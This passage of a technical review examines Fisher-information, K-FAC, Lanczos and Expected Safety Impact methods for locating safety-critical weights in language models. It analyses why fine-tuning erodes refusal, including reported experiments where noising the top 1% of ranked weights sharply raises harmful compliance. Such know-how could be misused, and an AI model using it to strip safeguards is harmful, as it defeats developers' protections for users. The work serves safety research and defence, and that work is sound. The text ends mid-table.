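Guo and colleagues calculate a utility Fisher matrix on 100 science questions and compare how concentrated its eigenvalues are with those of the safety Fisher matrix. Two equally concentrated matrices can have the same leading directions or completely different ones, so this comparison doesn't show whether the safety directions also matter for utility. *MixSD* (2026), which studies how to teach models new facts, uses a broader set of 979 examples from mathematics, programming and general-knowledge tests.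 A set this broad would better test whether a direction matters only for safety.

Defences can sometimes use Fisher scores that don't separate safety-relevant weights from generally important ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts elastic weight consolidation to preserve refusal during fine-tuning. This method penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher importance. When that importance is computed on safety prompts, the penalty approximates the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on those prompts, ignoring interactions between weights. If the penalty also protects some weights of general importance, it slows learning. *SafeAnchor* (2026) protects directions instead of individual weights, using the leading Fisher eigenvectors from a set of safety examples.

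Specificity matters more when researchers claim to have separated safety from other abilities. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses Fisher eigenvectors to split each fine-tuning update into an alignment-critical part and a task-specific part. It presents the sizes of these parts in each layer as evidence that the two are structurally separable. But projecting an update onto any subspace, even a random one, splits it into two orthogonal parts. Showing that the parts are separable would require testing how each one affects safety and task performance.

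### First-order sensitivity: Expected Safety Impact

Another approach is to measure the slope of a safety score directly. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, define $S(\theta)$ as the average probability, according to a judge model, that replies to harmful prompts are safe. A small weight change alters the score by about $\sum_i (\partial S/\partial\theta_i)\,\Delta\theta_i$, so the effect of each weight depends on its slope and on how far it moves. Their measure, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), multiplies the two:

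$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

The standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is a proxy for how far the weight is likely to move. Ranking by the gradient alone assumes that all weights move equally far, and multiplying the gradient by the weight's own size assumes that larger weights move further. Qi and colleagues argue that both assumptions ignore differences between layers and modules. When the gradient is multiplied by the standard deviation instead, a weight with slope 2 and standard deviation 0.01 scores 0.02, which is lower than the 0.05 scored by a weight with slope 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. This scaling also helps with the problem of units, since storing a group of weights at a tenth of their size makes their slopes ten times larger and their standard deviation ten times smaller, leaving the scores unchanged.

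However, Qi and colleagues don't fully define $\sigma$. They calculate it from a single saved model, in which each weight has only one value, so they must take the deviation over some group of weights, but they don't specify which group. If it is a whole matrix, the scaling changes how matrices rank against each other but not how weights rank within one. The spread of a group's values may also be a poor predictor of how far fine-tuning will move them.

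The gradient can't be calculated directly because the model picks discrete tokens, a step that isn't differentiable. Qi and colleagues instead replace each chosen token with a weighted mixture of tokens (the Gumbel-softmax method), map the mixture to the judge's vocabulary by matching identical tokens, and backpropagate from the judge's output to the model's weights.

The slope and the Fisher matrix are closely connected. For any direction $d$,

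$$(d^\top\nabla S)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}(s)\; d^\top F d$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is the average variance of the safety score among replies to the same prompt. A direction with no Fisher curvature on these prompts therefore can't change the safety score to first order. The reverse isn't true: the change from "I cannot" to "I'm sorry" has high curvature and no effect on the score.

ESI can also miss weights that matter. Suppose the two-weight model has a 0.9 probability of refusing each of two harmful prompts, with inputs (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Raising the first weight makes refusal more likely for the first prompt and less likely for the second. The average slope is zero, so the weight's ESI is zero, but its diagonal Fisher entry is 0.81.

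To test the ranking, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the weights with the highest ESI and measured how often the model fully carried out harmful requests. They calculated ESI on one set of harmful prompts and tested on others. The table shows results on the HarmBench test set when they added noise to 1% of the weights, compared with the best of four earlier ranking methods.

| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Best earlier method | Top 1% by ESI |
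|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.0% | 13.4% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

Using a different judge to calculate ESI barely changed the results (59.3% instead of 59.1% for Llama-3 8B), so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge. In ordinary transformers, the highest-scoring weights were mostly in the middle layers, especially in the attention matrices that determine what information passes between positions. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks, they were mostly in the MLP blocks of later layers.

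The table is good evidence that safety is sensitive to these weights, but weaker evidence that the weights are specific to safety, because Qi and colleagues did not report general ability after adding the noise. The noise could have damaged other abilities too, although garbled text is unlikely to explain the rise in harmful replies, since only complete, on-target ones counted.

A training experiment by Qi and colleagues gives some evidence on specificity. They trained only the top 1% of weights on safe replies, for 100 steps. This lowered the base version of Llama-3 8B's compliance with WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, from 62.5% to 19.1%, close to the 17.6% they got by training every weight. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 55.6%. Training the top 1% also kept scores in mathematics, general knowledge and programming close to the original model's, whereas training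 every weight lowered them. The selected weights are therefore an efficient place to add safety, but this doesn't show that an already safe model stores its safety there.

In the second experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary tasks, changing only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI. Harmful compliance rose by at most 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench and 2.0 on WildJailbreak. When they changed a random 10% instead, it rose by about 9 to 18 points, and task performance was similar. This looks more promising than the result of Wei and colleagues, who froze up to 67% of a model's weights and still saw refusal collapse, but the two results are hard to compare. Qi and colleagues froze 90% of the weights and trained on news classification, medical questions and mathematics, whereas Wei and colleagues trained on general instructions. Freezing only the top-ranked weights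 would show whether that is enough to protect refusal.

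## Approximating curvature in models with billions of parameters

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of about 7 billion parameters, has 16.8 million entries. Its Fisher matrix therefore has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each, so researchers have to approximate it. Each approximation discards part of the Fisher matrix, and a direction can look sharp or flat only because of what was discarded.

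The curvature along a known direction $d$ is $d^\top F d$, the average squared slope along $d$, so researchers can compute it with one dot product per gradient, without building the matrix $F$. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, use a similar shortcut to predict how far a training step will shift a language model's outputs. They consider only the final weight matrix, which keeps the amount of computation small. In safety work, this restriction could miss important weights, because Qi and colleagues found that the most safety-critical weights in ordinary transformers were mostly in the middle layers. When the direction is unknown, researchers need an approximation of the matrix itself to search for it.

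### Diagonals and blocks

The approximation that takes the least compute keeps only the diagonal, which holds the average squared gradient of each weight. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) proposes getting it without extra compute from the squared gradients that many training algorithms already store. These algorithms usually average the gradients over a batch before squaring them, which can change the result. For example, if a weight's gradients are 1 and −1 for two replies, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0.

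A diagonal approximation leaves out all interactions between weights. In the two-weight refusal model above, it keeps only the entries 0.81 and 0.09. Its leading direction is (1, 0) instead of (3, 1), and its curvature along (1, −3) is 0.16, although a step in that direction has no effect on refusal. A diagonal approximation can therefore rank individual weights but not find a direction that combines them.

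A block-diagonal approximation keeps the interactions within each block, such as a layer or matrix, and sets those between blocks to zero. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two weights in different layers, and the curvature along each weight alone is 1. The true curvature is 2 along (1, 1), where the changes reinforce each other, and 0 along (1, −1), where they cancel. The approximation gives 1 in every direction, so it would miss a safeguard that several layers produce together.

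Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured how much interactions between layers matter in the Hessian of the training loss. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector covering all layers, then repeated the calculation with the vector's entries set to zero for every layer but one. If layers didn't interact, that layer's part of the result would be the same both times. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the two versions averaged 0.31. For a random vector, the squared cosine is roughly the share of the sum of squared entries in that layer's rows of the Hessian that comes from its own block. This suggests a share of about a tenth, compared with 4% if the sum were spread evenly over the 28 layers.

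In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the average cosine was 0.004 and the average error was 1.21 times the length of the full result. Missing interactions alone shouldn't produce an average error above 1, because for a random vector they are nearly orthogonal to the part that remains. Numerical noise may therefore explain some of the error.

### K-FAC: two small matrices instead of one huge one

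Even a single block is too large to store, so researchers often compress it with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC. As *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) explains, the method starts from an exact fact about gradients. Let $a$ be a layer's input at one token, and let $e$ be the error signal, which shows how the log-probability changes with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight matrix is then $e\,a^\top$. K-FAC averages the inputs and the error signals separately:

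$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes ee^\top\right] \;\approx\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]}_{A} \otimes \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[ee^\top]}_{B}$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. $A$ and $B$ together have 33.6 million entries, about 8 million times fewer than the full block. The eigenvectors of their Kronecker product are also easy to find. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, and $u$ is an eigenvector of $B$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then the matrix $uv^\top$ is a direction in weight space with curvature $\lambda\mu$.

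K-FAC averages error signals and inputs separately, which is accurate only if the error signals don't depend on the inputs. Suppose a layer with one output receives (1, 0) from harmful prompts and (0, 2) from harmless ones, equally often. The error signal is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, because later layers don't use the output in the harmless case. The true curvature is 2 for the first weight and 0 for the second. K-FAC multiplies the average squared error signal, 2, by the average squared inputs, 0.5 and 2, to get curvatures of 1 and 4. It therefore ranks the second weight above the first, even though the second has no effect.

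K-FAC also gives the wrong total in this example, 5 instead of 2. *LSVD* (2026), which studies model compression, warns that this error can differ in size between layers, so ranking directions from several layers together is unreliable. It suggests comparing the totals for each layer, which requires only the diagonal of the uncompressed matrix.

A variant called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one. In the example, it gives the correct curvatures of 2 and 0. But it can't fix eigenvectors that point the wrong way, which is a more serious problem for researchers who want to locate a direction.

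*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) measured the error that each approximation step adds in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In an eight-layer network after 100 passes through the data, 3% of the total error came from replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix and 13% from ignoring interactions between layers. Another 27% came from using K-FAC's eigenvectors and 58% from using its eigenvalues. The eigenvectors were less accurate in deeper networks.

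These shares may not carry over to the search for safety directions, because locating sensitive directions depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalues. Hong and colleagues wanted to trace predictions back to training examples, which requires the inverse of the matrix, where the smallest eigenvalues matter most. Even for that task, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that EK-FAC's correction brought no clear improvement in small language models.

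### Random projection and Lanczos iteration

Random projection compresses the gradients themselves. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix with 4,096 rows reduces it to 4,096 numbers and roughly preserves the angles between gradients, with a typical error of 0.016 in the cosine. TrackStar, one of the methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, estimates curvature from gradients compressed this way. The resulting eigenvectors belong to the compressed space, so researchers need another pass through the data to convert them into directions in weight space.

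Lanczos iteration finds the leading eigenvectors without storing the matrix, because it needs only the product of the matrix with a vector $v$. For the Fisher matrix, this product is the average of $g\,(g^\top v)$ over sampled replies. For the Hessian, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) describes how to calculate the product exactly with two backpropagation passes, using memory proportional to the number of weights.

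The method works because repeated multiplication turns a vector towards the leading eigenvector. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13), which is already close to (1, 1). Lanczos iteration uses all of these intermediate vectors. As *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) sets out, each step has four parts:

1. Multiply the latest unit vector $q_j$ by the matrix to get $z$.
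2. Record $\alpha_j = q_j^\top z$.
3. Subtract from $z$ its components along all earlier vectors and $q_j$.
4. Record the remaining length $\beta_j$, and divide by it to get $q_{j+1}$.

The recorded numbers form a small matrix, with the $\alpha_j$ on the diagonal and the $\beta_j$ directly above and below it. Its largest eigenvalues approximate those of the full matrix, and its eigenvectors give the coefficients for combining the $q_j$ into directions in weight space. Rounding errors gradually reduce the orthogonality that the third step maintains, so careful implementations repeat the subtraction. Without the repetition, the same eigenvalue can appear several times.

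On eight GPUs, Granziol and Juarev needed 22 seconds for one matrix-vector product in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) uses 100 steps to find the largest Hessian eigenvalue during fine-tuning, which would take about 37 minutes at that speed. Memory is the bigger problem, because every $q_j$ is as large as the model. For 32 billion weights at two bytes each, 100 vectors take up 6.4 terabytes. When Granziol and Juarev analysed an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, they ran only ten steps and didn't keep all the vectors. This was enough to estimate eigenvalues but not to recover the corresponding directions.

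That analysis also found very large negative eigenvalues. A Fisher matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, so the Lanczos method can give very different results on the Hessian than on the Fisher matrix.

Numerical settings can also hide sharp directions. Granziol and Juarev estimate each Hessian product from the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

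In a model with 160 million parameters, a few large eigenvalues stood out when the step $\varepsilon$ was between 0.0001 and 0.001. With a step of 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

The table compares the storage each method needs for one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

| Method | Numbers stored | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full block | 280 trillion | All interactions within the matrix | Interactions with other matrices |
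| Diagonal | 16.8 million | Sensitivity to each weight | All interactions |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | Average patterns of inputs and of error signals | Which inputs go with which error signals |
| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | The same, with corrected curvatures | Eigenvectors that K-FAC can't represent |
| Projection to 4,096 dimensions | 16.8 million | Approximate angles between gradients | Explicit weight directions |
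| Lanczos, 100 steps | 1.7 billion | Leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors | Detail in the rest of the spectrum |

### The empirical Fisher and confident refusals

The gradient-based methods can approximate either the true Fisher matrix or the empirical one, which uses the answers in a dataset. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, describe versions of K-FAC for both, so readers can't tell from the name K-FAC which matrix is being approximated. *Complete-SVD* (2026) justifies the empirical version by arguing that the correct answer matters most to the loss.

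Kunstner and colleagues show that using the empirical Fisher can distort the curvature. It approaches the true Fisher if the model can reproduce the real distribution of answers and has seen enough data to learn it. But a large network can fit its training answers almost perfectly, which shrinks the gradients on those answers, and therefore the empirical Fisher, towards zero even if the loss is still curved. In one of their examples, a simple classifier that was right at least 85% of the time had a badly wrong empirical Fisher at its loss minimum.

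The consequences for refusal are inferred here from the definitions, not shown by experiment. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, and the dataset's answer is a refusal. The true Fisher is $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, as in the two-weight model. The empirical Fisher uses only the gradient for refusing, $(1-p)x$, so it is $(1-p)^2\,xx^\top$.

| Refusal probability | True | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
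| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the true value falls about 25-fold, while the empirical value falls 2,500-fold. Confident refusals therefore look far flatter in the empirical Fisher than in the true one. If the dataset instead contains harmful answers, the gradient is $-px$ and the empirical value is $p^2$, which at $p = 0.99$ is 0.98, about 99 times the true value.

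The empirical Fisher also gives most weight to the prompts that the model handles worst. If 99 prompts have a refusal probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.5, all with inputs of equal length, the uncertain prompt contributes 20% of the total curvature in the true Fisher and 96% in the empirical one. A leading eigenvector that seems to represent refusal in general may therefore come from one unusual prompt.

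Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in almost all cases and point out that using one sampled answer per prompt takes no more compute than using the dataset's answer. The sampled estimate is correct on average, but it can be very noisy when the model refuses confidently. If the model refuses each of 100 prompts 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that every sampled reply is a refusal, which makes the estimate identical to the empirical Fisher. Researchers can avoid this by drawing more samples or, where practical, by averaging exactly over the model's probabilities.

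### Small and repetitive samples

The number of sampled replies also limits how many sensitive directions can appear. Each reply's gradient adds one outer product to the Fisher matrix, so 100 replies give a matrix of rank at most 100, even in a space of 16.8 million dimensions. Finding only 100 directions with non-zero curvature is therefore no evidence that safety is low-dimensional. Treating each token's gradient separately raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

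K-FAC can instead produce a matrix whose rank is too high. With 100 tokens, $A$ and $B$ each have rank at most 100, but their Kronecker product can have rank 10,000. Most of those 10,000 directions come from pairing inputs with error signals that never occurred together.

Repetitive refusals can also make the curvature look concentrated. If 100 gradients have equal length and are orthogonal, each direction accounts for 1% of the total curvature. If every pair of gradients instead has a cosine of $\rho$, the share of the leading direction is

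$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{100}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the leading direction accounts for 50.5%. Replies that all begin "I'm sorry, but I can't" could produce such similar gradients simply because the model is writing the same words. This, too, is an inference from the algebra. It matters when comparing how concentrated two Fisher spectra are, as Guo and colleagues do. Harmless prompts whose answers also share a stock opening would be a useful control.

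Researchers can check whether the estimated leading directions are reliable by computing them on two separate halves of the data and measuring their overlap. *Learning Rate Matters* finds that about 500 training examples are enough to estimate the largest Hessian eigenvalue reliably. However, a stable eigenvalue is weaker evidence that the direction is reliable, because two samples can give similar eigenvalues but different directions.

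### K-FAC and memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to try to separate the weights a language model uses to recite memorised text from those it uses more generally. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public, and calculated $A$ and $B$ for its MLP matrices. They took the labels from the model's own predictions, so they were approximating the true Fisher.

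Earlier research had found that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues expected the directions involved in memorisation to have low curvature when averaged over many examples, because each memorised passage is sensitive to its own directions. Suppose each of 100 passages has a curvature of 50 along a direction of its own, and all of them have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. The average curvature is then 0.5 along each passage's own direction and 1 along the shared direction.

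To test this, they rewrote two MLP weight matrices in each of three late layers in terms of K-FAC's eigenvectors, and removed the components with the lowest curvature, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They then gave the model the openings of 500 passages it had memorised and counted how often it continued them word for word. The quotations in the table are a separate set of famous lines. BalancedSubnet is an earlier method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. The last row shows the result of keeping the largest singular vectors of the weights instead of the directions with the highest curvature.

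| Method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular vectors | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The K-FAC edit affected other abilities unevenly. The model performed at 95 to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning, 74 to 86% on recalling facts without a source, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

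This is good evidence that low-curvature directions matter for recitation, but weaker evidence that curvature is the best way to find them. Keeping the largest singular vectors worked about as well in this model and required no gradients, although K-FAC did better on quotations in a smaller model with 1 billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues also used memorised examples to choose which layers to edit, so the method relied partly on labels. They warn that memorised text might return after further training, and that estimates of the smallest eigenvalues could be numerically unreliable.

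The study did not test refusal, but the same averaging could hide a direction that matters for it. Suppose one text in 1,000 calls for a refusal, and the curvature along a refusal direction is 10 for that text and zero for the others. The average curvature is then 0.01. A direction that is flat on ordinary text can therefore be essential to safety, which is a reason to calculate a safety Fisher on harmful prompts.

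### A guard model's "Fisher weights"

Some methods name a different quantity after Fisher information. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which screen requests for harmful content before they reach another model. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions and found that this could weaken the models' safeguards. Their remedy penalizes movement of activations within a safety subspace during fine-tuning, and penalizes it more along directions with larger "Fisher weights".

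To find the subspace, they took activations from 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some of them repeated, and subtracted each class's average. They then added 32 copies of the difference of means, each multiplied by five, and kept the 32 leading singular vectors. For each direction $u_j$, the weight is

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}\left[(u_j^\top h)^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation. The formula contains no gradient and no output probability. It measures how large the activations are along $u_j$, not how much the model's answer would change if they moved. A Fisher weight for activations would instead be the average squared slope of the log-probability along $u_j$.

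The difference can reverse the ranking of directions. Suppose the activations are always 10 along a direction that has no effect on the answer, and either 1 or −1 along a direction that determines it. The weights are then 100 and 1. The penalty squares these weights, so it is 10,000 times as large for a movement along the irrelevant direction as for an equal movement along the decisive one.

Hossain and colleagues' weights $w_j$ are related to K-FAC. If the next weight matrix takes $h$ directly as input, $w_j$ is the average squared input along $u_j$, which comes from the matrix $A$. K-FAC would multiply this by a factor from $B$, the matrix of error signals. Each $w_j$ therefore contains only one of the two factors K-FAC uses to estimate sensitivity to changes in the weight matrix, and Hossain and colleagues apply it to changes in activations instead.

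The method may still be useful. The table shows the share of 20 harmful prompts that each guard model refused, as judged by keywords in its reply.

| Guard model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% | 5% | 20% |

Each prompt accounts for 5 percentage points, so only the changes in Granite Guardian are clearly larger than chance. Searching for refusal keywords is also a poor way to test a guard model, which can do its job by labelling a request "unsafe" without refusing it. LlamaGuard's low score before fine-tuning probably reflects this.

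The collapse of Granite Guardian may not be specific to safety. After ordinary fine-tuning, the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly 0.00 at the final layer, and so was their similarity to the original activations. Losing safeguards alone wouldn't normally produce exact zeros, but a numerical failure that left the activations at zero would. Such a failure would also explain why none of the replies were recognisable as refusing or complying. Testing the fine-tuned model on ordinary classification would help distinguish these explanations.

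A larger test of WildGuard is more convincing. Using LlamaGuard as the judge on four sets of harmful prompts, Hossain and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but was 3.6% with the penalty. This suggests that limiting movement in the subspace can help. But the test compares the complete method with no defence, so the benefit could come from the penalty alone. Repeating the experiment with every $w_j$ set to 1 would show whether the weights contribute anything, and using true Fisher weights would show whether curvature does.

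## Using Fisher directions to explain safety loss in fine-tuning

A safety Fisher matrix calculated before fine-tuning can be used to predict whether the training will damage safety. Damage should occur if training moves the weights along the matrix's leading directions, but not if it moves them elsewhere. Springer and colleagues use this idea to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. Guo and colleagues compare Fisher matrices before and after such training, and *SafeAnchor* tests whether refusal survives when updates are kept out of the leading directions.

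### How training could bend towards sensitive directions

Harmless training should almost never hit the sensitive directions by chance. If a step of length $\eta$ points in a random direction among $n$ weights, its expected KL divergence is

$$\frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)}{2n}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. Suppose ten directions in a model with a billion weights have an eigenvalue of 100 and the rest have 0. A random step of length 0.1 then produces about 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats, while an equal step along one of the ten produces 0.5. Springer and colleagues reject this null model because real safety loss is common, fast and strongly dependent on the training data.

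They propose that the fine-tuning gradient can start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and then turn towards them. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, $\nabla g$ the Hessian of that loss, and $P$ the projection onto the leading eigenvectors of the safety Fisher matrix $F$. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the leading eigenvalues are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most $\varepsilon$.
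2. Initial orthogonality: $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. Curvature coupling: $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\rVert \ge \gamma$.

The matrix $F^{1/2}$, whose square is $F$, converts a weight change into units of sensitivity, so that half the squared length of the result is the approximate KL divergence. After training for a time $t$ (roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), the weights have moved by

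$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3)$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, but the second has one proportional to $t^2$. The KL divergence depends on the square of that component, so damage should grow as $t^4$.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero. Its refusal score is a constant plus $y$, and it initially refuses with probability 0.9, so the curvature is 0.09 along $y$ and zero along $x$. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x + 2xy$. At the start, the loss falls fastest along $x$, which has no effect on refusal. Once $x$ is positive, decreasing $y$ also lowers the loss, so after a short training time $t$, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx -t^2$. The KL divergence is then about ½ × 0.09 × $t^4$ = 0.045$t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the gradient had overlapped with $y$ from the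 start, the KL divergence would have grown with $t^2$, and doubling the time would have multiplied it by only 4.

### Gaps in the derivation

Springer and colleagues prove their result in two steps. They bound the drift into the sensitive subspace from below, then bound the damage $\Delta u$ that this drift causes:

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \ge \tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t-O(t^3), \qquad \Delta u \ge \tfrac12\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta-\theta^*)\rVert^2 - O(\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^3)$$

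If we ignore the $t^3$ term, the drift bound is positive only after $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$. (The version in the paper's appendix multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the square root of the largest eigenvalue, which shifts this time.) Before then, the bound gives no information, and any initial overlap can cause damage that grows with $t^2$. The final corollary nevertheless gives fourth-power growth from $t = 0$.

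The corollary also gives the rate as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, but substituting the leading term of the drift bound into the damage bound gives $\gamma^2t^4/8$, without the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The definition of $\gamma$ already includes $F^{1/2}$, so multiplying by $\lambda$ counts the sensitivity twice. The final result of the proof in the appendix also omits $\lambda$. In the two-weight example, $\gamma = 0.6$, so $\gamma^2/8 = 0.045$, which matches the direct calculation, while multiplying by $\lambda = 0.09$ would give 0.004.

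The leftover term in the damage bound is a more serious problem. The weights move a distance of about $t$, so this term is of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The proof therefore doesn't establish fourth-power growth, and a slight change to the example shows that the result can fail. Let the refusal score be a constant plus $y + x^2$, and keep everything else the same. All three conditions still hold at the start, with the same $\gamma$, and the path is still $x \approx t$, $y \approx -t^2$. But $y$ and $x^2$ now nearly cancel, so the score changes by only about $t^4$ and the KL divergence grows with $t^8$. They cancel because the sensitive direction turns as the weights drift along the direction that was sensitive at the start.

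Springer and colleagues account for this turning in an appendix by subtracting a term $\rho t^2$ from the drift bound, where $\rho$ depends on how quickly the Fisher matrix changes. This term is of the same order as the drift, although their main text describes the correction as a constant factor and lower-order terms. The bound then stays positive only if $\gamma/2$ exceeds $\rho$. Their conclusion that safety loss is inevitable under their conditions is therefore stronger than the mathematics supports. The mechanism is possible, but how much it reduces safety depends on quantities that must be measured.

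The theorem also assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar algorithm, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately. A gradient orthogonal to the sensitive subspace can then produce an update that has a component in that subspace.

### Evidence on the rate of damage

No experiment discussed here measures the fourth-power rate. Springer and colleagues measured eigenvalues and the overlap of weight changes after fine-tuning, but not damage over time. They say the second-order calculation takes too much compute to be practical. However, the coupling condition requires only the product of the Hessian with one vector, $g$, which Granziol and Juarev's method computes in seconds even for large models. Estimating $\gamma$ for a real fine-tuning run therefore looks feasible, at least for sensitive directions already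 located.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a time course in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions and projected the accumulated weight change onto reference directions at each step. Two "danger" directions were the weight changes from training on harmful data, and a "safety" direction was the weight change from safety training. While the projection onto the danger directions rose from 0 to about 6, a safety score from a reward model fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The projection then rose more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.0. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout.

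Damage that starts slowly and then accelerates fits the theory of Springer and colleagues. The drift fits less well, because it was fastest at the beginning and curvature coupling predicts a slow start. This doesn't directly contradict the theory, because the danger directions are not Fisher eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues also didn't fit an exponent. They made the danger directions by supervised fine-tuning, the same method as the harmless run, but made the safety direction by preference training. The harmless run might therefore have moved towards the danger directions partly because supervised fine-tuning changes the weights in similar ways whatever the data. Projecting the harmless run's weight change onto the weight change from a second harmless dataset would test this.

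Harmful data may damage safety more directly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on only ten harmful examples, its updates overlapped with safety-relevant directions, and refusal weakened as those directions changed. Springer and colleagues would expect quadratic growth here, because the overlap is present from the start.

Researchers could measure the exponent fairly easily by saving the model after each of the first fine-tuning steps, calculating its KL divergence from the original on harmful prompts, and plotting divergence against time on logarithmic scales. A slope near 2 would indicate direct overlap, and a slope near 4 would support curvature coupling. Counting refusals alone would be less informative, because the refusal rate can stay at 100% while the underlying probabilities change.

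### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler prediction, that weight changes reaching further into the sensitive directions do more harm. For each weight matrix, they calculated gradients on 100 safe replies from a dataset, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions with a random matrix $R$, and formed a Fisher matrix $\hat F$. After fine-tuning, they compressed the weight change $\Delta W$ in the same way and calculated

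$$\mathrm{OS} = \left(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\right)^\top \hat F\, \left(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\right)$$

where vec writes the entries of a matrix as one long column. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the quadratic formula for the KL divergence, with the empirical Fisher in place of the true one. The eigenvalues of $\hat F$ fell off steeply, which Springer and colleagues take as support for their low-rank condition. That support is limited by the small number of gradients, as explained earlier.

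Two small models were fine-tuned on seven datasets, changing either all the weights or only a LoRA update. Another model then rated the harmfulness of their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. "Alpaca" is a set of ordinary instructions. The selected 100 are harmless examples that an earlier study chose because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2 3B, all weights | Llama-3.2 3B, LoRA |
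|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
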